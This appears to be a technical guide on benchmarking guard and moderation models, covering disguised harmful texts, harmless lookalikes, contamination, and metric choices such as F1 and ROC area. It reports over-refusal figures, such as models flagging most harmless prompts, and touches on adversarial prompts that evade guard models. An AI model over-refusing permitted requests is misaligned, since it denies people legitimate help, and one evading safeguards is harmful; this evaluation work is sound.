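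The altered requests also came wrapped in a standard instruction. When Zhang and colleagues put that instruction around unaltered text, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83%, so most of its over-refusal came from the instruction. Lookalikes therefore need to share everything that surrounds the disguised texts, and the test also needs plain harmless texts for comparison. Hu balanced the numbers of harmful and harmless texts in *Safety-Flag*, but balancing alone doesn't meet these requirements.

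*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is the historical model for this kind of test. It has 29 small tests, each for one type of wording. Eighteen contain hateful texts, and eleven contain harmless contrasts made by changing a hateful text as little as possible. Google's Perspective service judged 89.5% of the hateful texts correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The breakdown by wording shows where Perspective went wrong. For example, it passed fewer than one in five texts that quoted or mentioned hateful statements to condemn them.

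Lookalikes don't always carry over to another language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the design to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages had no direct equivalent.

Testers can also spoil the lookalikes by letting the model under test choose them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a study of images and prompts in which the researchers kept only harmless images that the guard model had already passed. The guard model's false-alarm rate on them was 0.0 to 0.4%, which is little evidence of how often it blocks harmless material. The paper itself reports blocking rates of 76 to 81% on harmless text chosen to be difficult, which don't represent ordinary traffic either. To estimate precision on a live platform, a tester needs a separate sample of ordinary harmless posts.

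A test that contains only harmful posts can't show how often a model flags harmless ones, such as those that use reclaimed slurs. In Chance and Chang's audit, WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged nearly all the derogatory posts, but also 100% of those with reclaimed slurs. Its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots, so using it on standalone posts may explain part of the error.

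### Label independently

The writer of a test message knows what it is supposed to mean, so other people should label it, without seeing the model's verdict. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each text. On 99.4% of the texts, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed the 22 texts with less agreement and others made from the same templates, 173 in total. They had already left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful. Excluding disputed cases makes it likely that a recorded miss is a real one, but it also makes the test easier than actual moderation. Keeping the disputed texts and reporting their results separately avoids this trade-off.

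Labellers and models should also have the same information. In Chance and Chang's audit, at least five members of the communities concerned labelled each post, but they were told to suppose that its author belonged to the group. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were given only the post. Some of the models' apparent errors may come from that difference.

Using a language model to label test data can favour moderation systems from the same developer. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* used an OpenAI model as a judge and suggests that this probably contributed to the strong results of OpenAI's moderation service.

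Labellers should record separately whether a text is coded and whether it is harmful. In the benchmark by Wan and colleagues, models only had to say whether a review contained coded language. Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92% of the coded reviews with a precision of 67%, while Qwen2.5-7B found 43% with a precision of 80%. These results don't measure how well either model would moderate, because the most common code in the collection only makes a sentence sound playful, and a complaint about a restaurant usually breaks no policy. A model may also detect that a phrase is coded without being able to interpret it, so recall on harmful posts has to be calculated from the harm label.

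### Keep part of the set unpublished

Once a test is public, its texts can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to it. The simplest protection is to split the finished test at random and publish only half. The halves differ only by chance, so if a later model does much better on the published half, exposure is the likely reason. With 200 messages in each half, chance alone can produce a difference of up to about ten percentage points.

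A comparison between old public prompts and new ones is harder to interpret. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts.

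These figures measure accuracy, and the two sets contain very different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A model that rarely flags anything therefore scores much lower on the new set even if its recall stays the same. The last two columns below estimate recall from Young's figures, assuming that each model's false-alarm rate was the same on both sets. These estimates are rough, partly because Young's counts for the individual sources add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total.

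| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but almost all of that drop comes from the mixture. Granite Guardian's small drop is weak evidence that it works well, because it missed half of the harmful prompts in both sets, about as many as random guessing would miss.

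Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than the 8.2-point margin of error Young gives for the new prompts. One explanation is contamination: the model had seen the public prompts, or close copies, in training. The other is that the new prompts were harder. They place the harmful aim in a plausible business or research setting, while many of the public ones are blunt. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. The set is also small, and more than half of the prompts belong to two types. Some labels look doubtful. One new prompt, given as an example of what models should have caught, is a general question about which measures protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless.

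The test shows that Qwen3Guard did badly on this kind of prompt but, as Young accepts, it can't show why. New prompts in the same blunt style as the public ones would have helped, since a large drop on those would point to contamination.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. A small detector of attacks on chatbots had a perfect F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 examples that were new to it, the detector caught nothing, so its F1 was zero. Here too, the new examples may have been different in kind as well as unfamiliar. They come from JailbreakBench, a collection that Young counted as public, so whether a test is "unseen" depends on the model.

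Keeping the test texts secret prevents outsiders from checking their labels. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a hosted service means sending the texts to the company that runs it. The tester should treat them as exposed afterwards.

### A paired test with 400 messages

Suppose a tester has 400 harmful messages, each in a plain and a disguised version. The model catches 360 of the plain versions and 140 of the disguised ones, so recall falls from 90% to 35%. It catches 130 messages in both forms, 230 only in plain form and 10 only in disguised form, and it misses 30 in both.

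| | Disguised version caught | Disguised version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version caught | 130 | 230 | 360 |
| Plain version missed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 260 | 400 |

The model missed 260 disguised versions. It caught 230 of the same messages in plain words, so disguise caused those misses. It missed the other 30 in plain words too, for reasons of policy or threshold. Better handling of disguised language could recover the 230 but probably not the 30. The model also caught 10 messages only in disguise. This may be chance, or the odd wording may have raised the score, and the lookalikes can help show whether it did.

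The 35% is an estimate from a sample. Its 95% interval is approximately

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / 400) = 0.35 ± 0.047

or about 30 to 40%. Breaking the results down by type of wording widens the interval quickly. With eight types of 50 messages each, a recall of 35% for one type would be uncertain by about 13 points either way.

McNemar's test checks whether the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. It ignores the 130 messages caught in both forms and the 30 missed in both, since these don't favour either version. That leaves 240 *discordant pairs*, where the verdicts differ. If disguise made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and we would expect about 120 of each kind. The actual split is 230 against 10. The test statistic is

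(230 − 10)² / (230 + 10) = 201.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so a value of about 202 practically rules out chance.

When there are few discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the probability directly, as with coin tosses. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama and Qwen on the same 100 altered harmful requests and found seven on which the models' responses differed, all in the same direction. The probability of seven tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. For five tosses it is 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

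A tiny probability doesn't mean a large effect, so the tester should also report the size of the drop, which is 55 points, give or take about 5. Treating the two sets of 400 as unrelated would give nearly the same margin of error, so the main benefit of pairing in this example is that it separates the 230 from the 30.

All this assumes the disguised versions are still legible. If 112 of them (28%) had lost their meaning and the model had let them all through, its recall on the remaining 288 would be 49%. Checking legibility could therefore affect the result more than sampling error does.

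### Writers who revise after being blocked

A fixed test gives the model one chance to flag each text. On a platform, a writer whose post disappears can reword it and try again. Suppose the model has a 35% chance of flagging each version, independently of the others. Then 65% of the messages get through on the first attempt, 88% within two and 96% within three. Real attempts aren't independent, because writers learn from what the filter blocks and get better at avoiding it. But some give up, and the platform may suspend their accounts. A fixed test can't measure any of this, because its texts don't change in response to the model.

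*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with fixed texts can substantially understate how much even leading models miss when writers adapt.

The same problem affects comparisons over time. Disguises collected last year got past last year's filters, and a new model may have trained on them. Its recall will probably be higher on that set than on the disguises people adopt once it is in use. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck can't follow changes in language. Testers can partly make up for this by adding new posts regularly, dating every text and reporting recall on the most recent ones separately.

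## How the choice of metric changes which model looks best

Testers usually rank models by reducing the four counts from a finished test to a single metric. The choice of metric can change which model ranks first, even when the verdicts are the same.

In *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025), the choice of metric changed which of three older general-purpose models looked best. Each model judged the same 5,080 YouTube comments, of which two annotators had marked 1,334 as bullying, harassment or threats.

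| Model | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 212 | 143 | 88.7% | 84.1% | 0.863 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 167 | 354 | 76.7% | 87.5% | 0.818 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 373 | 83 | 92.0% | 72.0% | 0.808 |

Claude has the best precision, Gemini the best recall and GPT-4.1 the best F1, which combines the two. The raw counts are more useful for choosing between them. GPT-4.1 caught 161 more harmful comments than Claude but raised 60 more false alarms. Gemini caught 45 more than GPT-4.1 but raised 211 more false alarms. GPT-4.1 is therefore the best choice for a platform that considers a miss about as bad as a false alarm. Gemini is the better choice only if a miss is at least 4.7 times as bad.

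These ratios apply only to this test, where 26% of the comments are harmful because Muminovic picked videos that attracted a lot of abuse. At 1% prevalence and the same error rates, each additional harmful comment caught would come with far more false alarms. GPT-4.1 would then beat Claude only if a miss were at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, and Gemini would beat GPT-4.1 only if a miss were at least 165 times as bad.

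### F1 and F-beta

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. A model with 99% precision and 10% recall has an ordinary average of 54.5% but an F1 of only 0.18. For this reason *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) recommends F1 when harmful cases are rare and accuracy would mislead. The same formula written in counts is

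F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

A miss and a false alarm lower F1 equally. F1 doesn't include the harmless texts that the model correctly left alone, and *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that their number can change arbitrarily without affecting the score.

Disguise lowers F1 much more than it lowers precision. In the running example, F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.79 when 30% of the harmful posts are disguised, and to 0.56 at 70%, when precision is still 89%. But F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes more often. Precision of 90% with recall of 60% gives an F1 of 0.72, and so does precision of 60% with recall of 90%. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, ranks guard models by average F1 but, for this reason, also reports recall and the share of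 safe content allowed.

F1 also depends on prevalence. A model that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the prevalence p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). Artificial Analysis averages three test sets, including ToxicChat, where roughly 7% of prompts are toxic, and XSTest, where 44% are unsafe. Flagging everything would score about 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, so a score of 0.6 would show real skill on ToxicChat but none on XSTest.

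F-beta lets the tester weight the two errors differently:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β = 2 in the F-score makes a miss count as much as four false alarms, while β = 0.5 makes a false alarm count as much as four misses. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) notes that the weighting has to come from considerations outside the data, such as how much damage each error does. Using F1 is also a choice of weighting, and *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) argues that F1 is rarely the best compromise between ranking models by precision and ranking them by recall.

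### The area under the ROC curve

F1 measures a model's performance at one threshold. A *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it is 1 for perfect scores and 0.5 for random ones. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text outscores a randomly chosen harmless one, so prevalence doesn't affect it.

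A badly chosen threshold doesn't affect a model's area under the ROC curve. This makes the area useful for comparing models, but it can mislead a buyer, because it measures how well a model's scores separate hateful from harmless texts, not how much the model catches as delivered. On ToxiGen, for example, Perspective's area was about 0.83, although it missed three quarters of the hateful texts.

The area under the ROC curve averages recall over all false-alarm rates, including those no platform would accept. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports nearly equal areas for two guard models on one of its two tracks, 0.913 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.897 for Qwen3Guard. But with the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of the harmful cases and Qwen3Guard caught 69%. On the other track, Llama Guard 4 had an area of 0.80 but caught only 49% of the harmful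 cases under the same limit.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

The other common curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A model with random scores gets an area equal to the prevalence, which is about 0.01 in the running example and 0.5 on a balanced test. Areas from tests with different prevalence are therefore not comparable.

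Several developers of guard models prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. *Granite Guardian* (2024), on IBM's guard models, calls it particularly valuable for evaluating the trade-off between precision and recall on unsafe material. *TWGuard* (2026) adopts it because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when two models' curves cross, as they often do, this area favours the model that does better at low false-alarm rates. That is reasonable when harmful posts are rare, because only low false-alarm rates are then practical.

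One public leaderboard for guard models ranks by F1 instead of the area under the precision-recall curve, which its developers found overemphasises precision at the expense of recall and so hides important details of performance. Many moderation services also don't return scores, so *Poly-Guard* (2025) could not calculate the area for them and reported F1, recall and the false-alarm rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the widespread belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally a better metric than the area under the ROC curve when one class is rare. They also show that it can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. On a platform, it could therefore reward a model for improving in communities with a lot of harmful content while neglecting the others.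 Estimates of the precision-recall curve are also imprecise when the test is small or harmful texts are rare, as *Resolving power* notes.

The leaderboard's objection applies especially to disguised material, because disguise pushes harmful posts far down the ranking. Suppose the lowest-ranked harmful post in the running example is in 50,000th place, and a better model moves it up to 20,000th, past 30,000 harmless posts. Precision at its position rises only from 2% to 5%, so the precision-recall area barely changes. The post's contribution to the ROC area rises much more, because it now outranks about 81% of harmless posts instead of 51%. But a platform that flags only the top 1,000 posts would miss it with both models.

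### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

A more direct method is to set each model's threshold to keep false alarms within a tolerable limit, then compare recall. *Granite Guardian* reports recall at false-alarm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. In the running example, those limits allow 9,900, 990 and 99 false alarms. If a model caught 700 of the 1,000 harmful posts at each limit, its precision would be 7%, 41% and 88%. The 10% limit in the misuse benchmark is therefore much too loose for ordinary social media traffic.

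A strict limit on false alarms requires a large sample of harmless texts. With 1,000 harmless texts, a limit of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so a single odd text can move the threshold. The tester should also set the threshold on different texts from those used to report the result. When the misuse benchmark did this, the false-alarm rate on one track was 11%, slightly over its limit. If a model returns only verdicts, the tester can't choose the false-alarm rate and can only report it alongside recall.

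Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate can still hide weakness on disguised material if the test mixes it with plain material. For example, at the same false-alarm rate, model A might catch 95% of plain harmful posts and 20% of disguised ones, while model B catches 88% and 70%. If 10% of the harmful posts are disguised, A has the higher recall, 87.5% against 86.2%. If 30% are disguised, B has the higher recall, 82.6% against 72.5%. Measuring recall separately for plain and disguised posts shows which model handles disguise better, whatever the mixture.

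### Fourteen guard models on one benchmark

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 models on 79,331 texts from four public collections, with 54.7% of the texts harmful. They argue that recall is the critical measure and call models with high precision but low recall dangerously conservative. The table shows six of the models, plus an imaginary one that flags every text. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

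| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 46% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 77.3% | 74.9% | 0.761 | 31% | 2.4% |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 68.8% | 76.8% | 0.726 | 25% | 2.7% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 45.5% | 82.2% | 0.586 | 12% | 3.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 33.3% | 78.5% | 0.468 | 11% | 3.0% |
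| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.380 | 7% | 3.4% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 54.7% | 0.707 | 100% | 1.0% |

The false-alarm rates take three steps. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.86% of the 43,393 harmful texts, or about 10,790. Those make up 80.68% of its flags, so it also flagged about 2,580 harmless texts. Dividing by the 35,938 harmless texts gives 7.2%. (One of the paper's figures shows different counts for several models. The results used here agree with the paper's separate breakdown by dataset.)

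Of the 14 models, Qwen3Guard has the highest recall, ShieldGemma the highest precision, and NVIDIA's Nemotron the highest F1 and accuracy. Flagging everything beats eight of them on F1. It beats all 14 on F-beta with β = 2, which gives recall more weight. Flagging everything scores 0.86 on that metric, and the best model, Qwen3Guard, scores 0.80. Flagging everything would also rank first on recall alone, because it misses nothing.

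If prevalence were 1% and error rates stayed the same, the F1 ranking would change almost completely. ShieldGemma would move from 10th to first, gpt-oss-safeguard from 13th to second, and Qwen3Guard from second to 11th. Even in first place, ShieldGemma would have an F1 of only 0.07, and more than 96% of its flags would be wrong.

False-alarm rates would probably be lower on real traffic. All the harmless texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection in which Perspective had scored every text for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues counted a text from it as harmful if its highest score was above 0.5. About 79% of the "harmless" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so Perspective had rated most of them at least somewhat toxic. From the paper's results with the threshold at 0.3, one can calculate that the false-alarm rates on the lowest-scoring texts are about 25% for Qwen3Guard and 3% for gpt-oss-safeguard,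 roughly half the original rates or less.

### How the labels affect the ranking

RealToxicityPrompts also supplied 73% of the benchmark's harmful texts, so for most of them a "miss" means that a guard model's label differed from Perspective's. The difference was often over a borderline case, since more than half of the texts from this collection scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

These labels may have another problem. Each score averages the toxicity of a prompt and its continuation, but the paper says the evaluation covered only prompts. If the guard models never saw the continuations, some of their misses are texts whose toxicity was in the continuation.

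Harsh and colleagues tested whether the 0.5 line mattered by moving it from 0.3 to 0.7, and they report that the model rankings are stable. That is true of the leaders on recall. The F1 ranking is not stable at all:

| Score above which a text counts as harmful | Share harmful | Model with best F1 | Its F1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.6% | Qwen3Guard | 0.819 | 0.951 |
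| 0.4 | 79.3% | Qwen3Guard | 0.822 | 0.885 |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | Nemotron Safety | 0.761 | 0.707 |
| 0.6 | 32.0% | DynaGuard | 0.618 | 0.485 |
| 0.7 | 24.4% | Granite Guardian | 0.553 | 0.393 |

Four different models rank first depending on how they are scored, even though their verdicts stay the same. Qwen3Guard falls to tenth at the strictest cutoff. The paper justifies its cutoff of 0.5 by saying that F1 peaks there, but F1 is higher at 0.4 for each of the five models with the highest recall.

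Harsh and colleagues also report a "ROC-AUC" for each model, but the values match the average of recall and the share of harmless texts left unflagged at a single operating point, so they can mislead readers about how the models would perform at other thresholds. The same calculation on Perspective's ToxiGen results would give about 0.62, compared with 0.83 from its full range of scores. The low figure for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.588, therefore doesn't show that it performs poorly at every threshold.

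The data only weakly support the paper's claim that larger models are no safer. The correlation between size and recall across the 14 models was 0.21, which is positive, although the paper calls it inverse at one point. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong benefit from size. The models also differ in policy, training and design. Comparing sizes within one family removes many of these differences, and Wu and colleagues provide figures for five families. On prompts, the largest version had a higher F1 than the smallest in all five, with gains ranging from almost nothing for YuFeng-XGuard to 25 points for Llama Guard 3.

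### The "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard's place at the top of the recall ranking depends on how the testers interpret "controversial", one of its three labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines the label as covering content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which different applications' policies differ. To create the training labels, the developers built a lenient and a severe version of the model, applied both to the same data, and labeled text "controversial" where the results differed.

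Harsh and colleagues counted the label as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard's results would have looked like this:

| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 0.756 | 46% |
| Safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 0.613 | 7% |

Under the second reading, Qwen3Guard ranks tenth on recall but has the best precision of the 14 models. It beats ShieldGemma on both measures. It also catches nearly twice as many harmful texts as gpt-oss-safeguard at about the same false-alarm rate, so at that rate it is clearly the better model on this benchmark. The overall recall ranking doesn't allow that comparison because it ranks models without regard to false alarms, placing one with 46% false alarms alongside one with 7%.

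Harsh and colleagues argue that the extra recall is worth the lost precision. Counting the "controversial" label as unsafe catches about 16,150 more harmful texts and flags about 14,050 more harmless ones. So 53% of the "controversial" texts were harmful, compared with 41% of all the texts the model did not call unsafe. The label therefore carried some information, but not much. If 1% of posts were harmful, the same change would produce about 100 false alarms for every additional harmful post caught.

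"Qwen3Guard Technical Report" calculates F1 twice for each benchmark, once counting "controversial" as unsafe and once counting it as safe, and uses the better score in the average. The report explains that it does this because benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis is strict, so counting "controversial" as unsafe fits its labels better, while OpenAI's moderation test set is more permissive. Deployers who know their own policy could choose the suitable reading in advance.

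The comparison is uneven because the published average uses the test labels to choose the reading for each benchmark, while rival models get only one reading. On seven sets of English prompts, the 8B model's average F1 score is 90.0 out of 100. With a single reading throughout, it averages 86.2 or 86.3, depending on the reading, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. On AI responses, choosing the reading for each benchmark raises the average only from 83.6 to 83.9.

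*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a competing system, criticises Qwen3Guard for making deployers accept or reject the whole "controversial" group. A platform that wants to act on borderline threats but not on borderline politics can't do so with that choice alone. The competing system lets deployers choose the categories and set a continuous threshold.

### Whether the misses come from disguise

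Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of harmful texts in explicit categories but 83.0% in implicit ones. They suggest that it matches keywords instead of understanding meaning. If so, disguise would explain much of its low recall.

The paper doesn't list which categories it counts as explicit or implicit, but the averages are consistent with violence and self-harm being explicit, and harassment, profanity and threats being implicit. Profanity is hardly implicit, though, and a model that relied on keywords should find swear words easily, yet Llama Guard missed 88% of the profane texts.

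A difference in policy better explains at least some of these misses. Nemotron's category list, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, includes harassment, threats and profanity, and Nemotron missed only 15% of the profane texts. Qwen3Guard's policy covers insults, harassment and threats. A developer might reasonably decide that a chatbot guard should allow swearing.

Policy doesn't explain all the misses, however. ShieldGemma's four categories include harassment, yet it missed 83.5% of the texts in that category. Its threshold may be too high, or Perspective may have labelled many mildly rude texts as harassment. The benchmark can't separate these causes because it has no plain versions of the texts for comparison. The paper's category table is also hard to interpret because its counts add up to 78,380, but there are only 43,393 harmful texts.

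A model can also be conservative in one test and not in another. When Harsh and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard policies that they had written themselves, the model missed 75% of the harmful texts. Wu and colleagues found an F1 of 87 for the same model on harmful and harmless prompts. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports an average F1 of 86 over seven sets of English prompts. In the same paper, the model flagged 90.5% of 1,000 harmless prompts chosen to look toxic. ShieldGemma had few false alarms and many misses in the 14-model comparison, but the opposite in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

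### Models that err in opposite directions

A model can have the highest F1 and still raise many false alarms. In the same tests by Manohararajah and Thangarasa, Qwen3Guard-4B had the highest average F1 on English prompts, 89.9, but it flagged 82% of the harmless prompts that looked toxic. Their own 4B guard had an F1 of 88.9 and flagged only 7%, so the one-point difference in F1 was a poor guide to the difference in false alarms. The two researchers were promoting that guard, which is a reason for caution about the exact figures, and results on prompts this difficult are weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary traffic.

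Hu measured the direction of error by subtracting each model's miss rate from its false-alarm rate and averaging the difference over the seven benchmarks in *Safety-Flag*. A positive result means that a model flags too much, and a negative result means that it misses too much.

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | +0.77 | 53.6% |
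| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | +0.30 | 74.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | +0.20 | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | −0.11 | 79.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | −0.44 | 67.8% |

Llama and OLMo differ mainly in which error they make, and which of them looks better depends on the version of F1. Hu uses *macro-F1*, which calculates F1 separately for harmful and harmless texts and averages the two. OLMo scores 0.64 on this measure and Llama 0.44. Ordinary F1, calculated for harmful texts only, is about 0.67 for Llama and 0.59 for OLMo. Llama scores higher on ordinary F1 despite flagging 85% of harmless texts, because even indiscriminate flagging is right half the time on a balanced test.

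These directions stayed the same when Hu repeated the test with different random seeds or left out any one benchmark. But when Hu tested four models on three benchmarks with the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped in the prompt, the direction reversed in four of the 12 combinations, all involving Gemma or OLMo. A deployer who uses a different prompt can't assume that the published error rates will apply.

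On average, dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but they didn't always catch more harmful texts. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of them and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Hu links ShieldGemma's misses to its narrow policy, which leaves out most of the harms in one of the benchmarks.

Hu also shows how the best choice changes with prevalence and with the relative cost of a miss. If p is the prevalence and a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, the average cost per text is

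cost = (1 − p) × false-alarm rate + p × c × miss rate

At 1% prevalence, OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the models compared, even when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm (c = 10). But at that ratio its weighted error is 0.151, while flagging nothing gives 0.100. OLMo is better than no filter only when a miss is at least 21 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems easy to justify for a threat of violence, but probably not for a mild insult.

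### The case for putting recall first

Harsh and colleagues put recall first because missing a harmful text can do more damage than flagging a harmless one. Artificial Analysis also puts recall first for medical tools, child safety and regulated systems, where one miss can be unacceptable. Muminovic makes a similar point about cyberbullying, where a single overlooked comment can hurt its target deeply.

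Disguise strengthens this argument, because users complain about false alarms but misses go unnoticed. A team that fixes only the errors it notices will improve precision while its misses increase. All three models in Muminovic's study, including the one with 92% precision, had trouble with sarcasm, coded insults and slang that mixes languages.

But prioritizing recall makes sense only with a limit on false alarms. The 14-model comparison had no such limit, and the model with the highest recall flagged nearly half of the harmless texts.

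### The case for putting precision first

Wrongly flagging a post can make someone lose an account or stop a support group from discussing the abuse its members have suffered. If a platform removes flagged posts automatically, it does this harm without any human judgement. Artificial Analysis therefore recommends that social platforms, consumer chatbots and creative tools prioritize letting safe content through and accept a few misses. *TWGuard* reports from deployment experience that false alarms can substantially worsen the product for users and raise maintenance costs.

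Limited reviewing capacity is another reason, because it can mean that reviewers find more harmful posts with the lower-recall model. At the error rates from the 14-model comparison, Qwen3Guard would flag about 46,400 posts in the running example, including 840 of the 1,000 harmful ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard would flag about 7,400, including only 249 harmful ones. If reviewers could read only 1,000 flagged posts, chosen at random, they would find about 18 harmful posts with Qwen3Guard and about 34 with gpt-oss-safeguard.

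If the reviewers could read every flagged post, Qwen3Guard would find more than three times as many harmful posts, but they would have to read over six times as many posts. Neither workload is realistic for most platforms. At 1% prevalence, a platform needs a much lower false-alarm rate before comparing recall is useful.

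## Estimating misses in live traffic

Live traffic has no labels, so a platform can't count the misses as a tester can with a labeled test set. In the running example with 30% of the harmful posts disguised, the model flags 740 posts and passes 99,260, and the platform can't tell that 310 of the unflagged posts are harmful.

Precision is still easy to measure because reviewers only have to read flagged posts. Reviewing a random 200 of the 740 flags would put precision at about 93%, give or take 3.5 points. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe measuring precision as statistically simple and measuring recall as resource-intensive. To calculate recall, the platform also needs the number of misses, and a labeller would have to read about 320 unflagged posts to find one.

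### Verification bias

A test set made of posts that reviewers have already read needs no new labels. But if reviewers read only flagged posts, every harmful post in the set is one that the model caught, so the model's recall on that set is 100%. Statisticians call this *verification bias*, a term from medicine, where doctors may confirm a diagnosis only in patients who test positive.

Adding user-reported posts to the set helps only a little. If reviewers confirm 40 reports of harmful posts that the model missed, the set contains 690 caught posts and 40 missed ones. Recall then appears to be 94.5% but is really 69%. Reports are also a poor guide to how much harmful material people see. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the two across policies at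 the image-sharing site Pinterest.

The same bias can make a better model look worse. Suppose a new model catches 640 of the 690 harmful posts that the old model caught, plus 150 of the 310 that the old model missed. The new model catches 100 more harmful posts than the old one. But on a test set made of the old model's reviewed flags, the new model's recall is 93% and the old model's is 100%.

### Lawyers who overestimated their recall

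People who know their material well can still be badly wrong about recall. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched documents for words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests. Two paralegals turned each request into searches and revised them until the lawyer who wrote it believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

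Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%.

For most requests, less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of everything would have needed to be very large. The researchers instead sampled from groups of unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had not retrieved them. Relevant documents outside those groups were not counted, so the 20% recall figure is a maximum.

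Many of the missed documents described the subject in different words from those in the search. When the lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, the search used the word "accident". Critics of the company's conduct tended to use that word, but people who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". These euphemisms lowered recall in the same way that disguise does, even though the writers weren't trying to defeat a search program.

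The lawyers saw only what STAIRS retrieved, and about four fifths of that was relevant. Blair and Maron suspected that the lawyers were confusing precision with recall, and checked whether precision was unusually high for requests that satisfied the lawyers on the first attempt. It was somewhat higher, at 85.4%, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Today's language models don't depend on exact words the way STAIRS did, so the 20% figure doesn't apply to them. The overconfidence might still apply, since a moderation team also sees mainly what its system finds. Few teams could repeat the study to find out, because it took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

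### Sampling the unflagged posts

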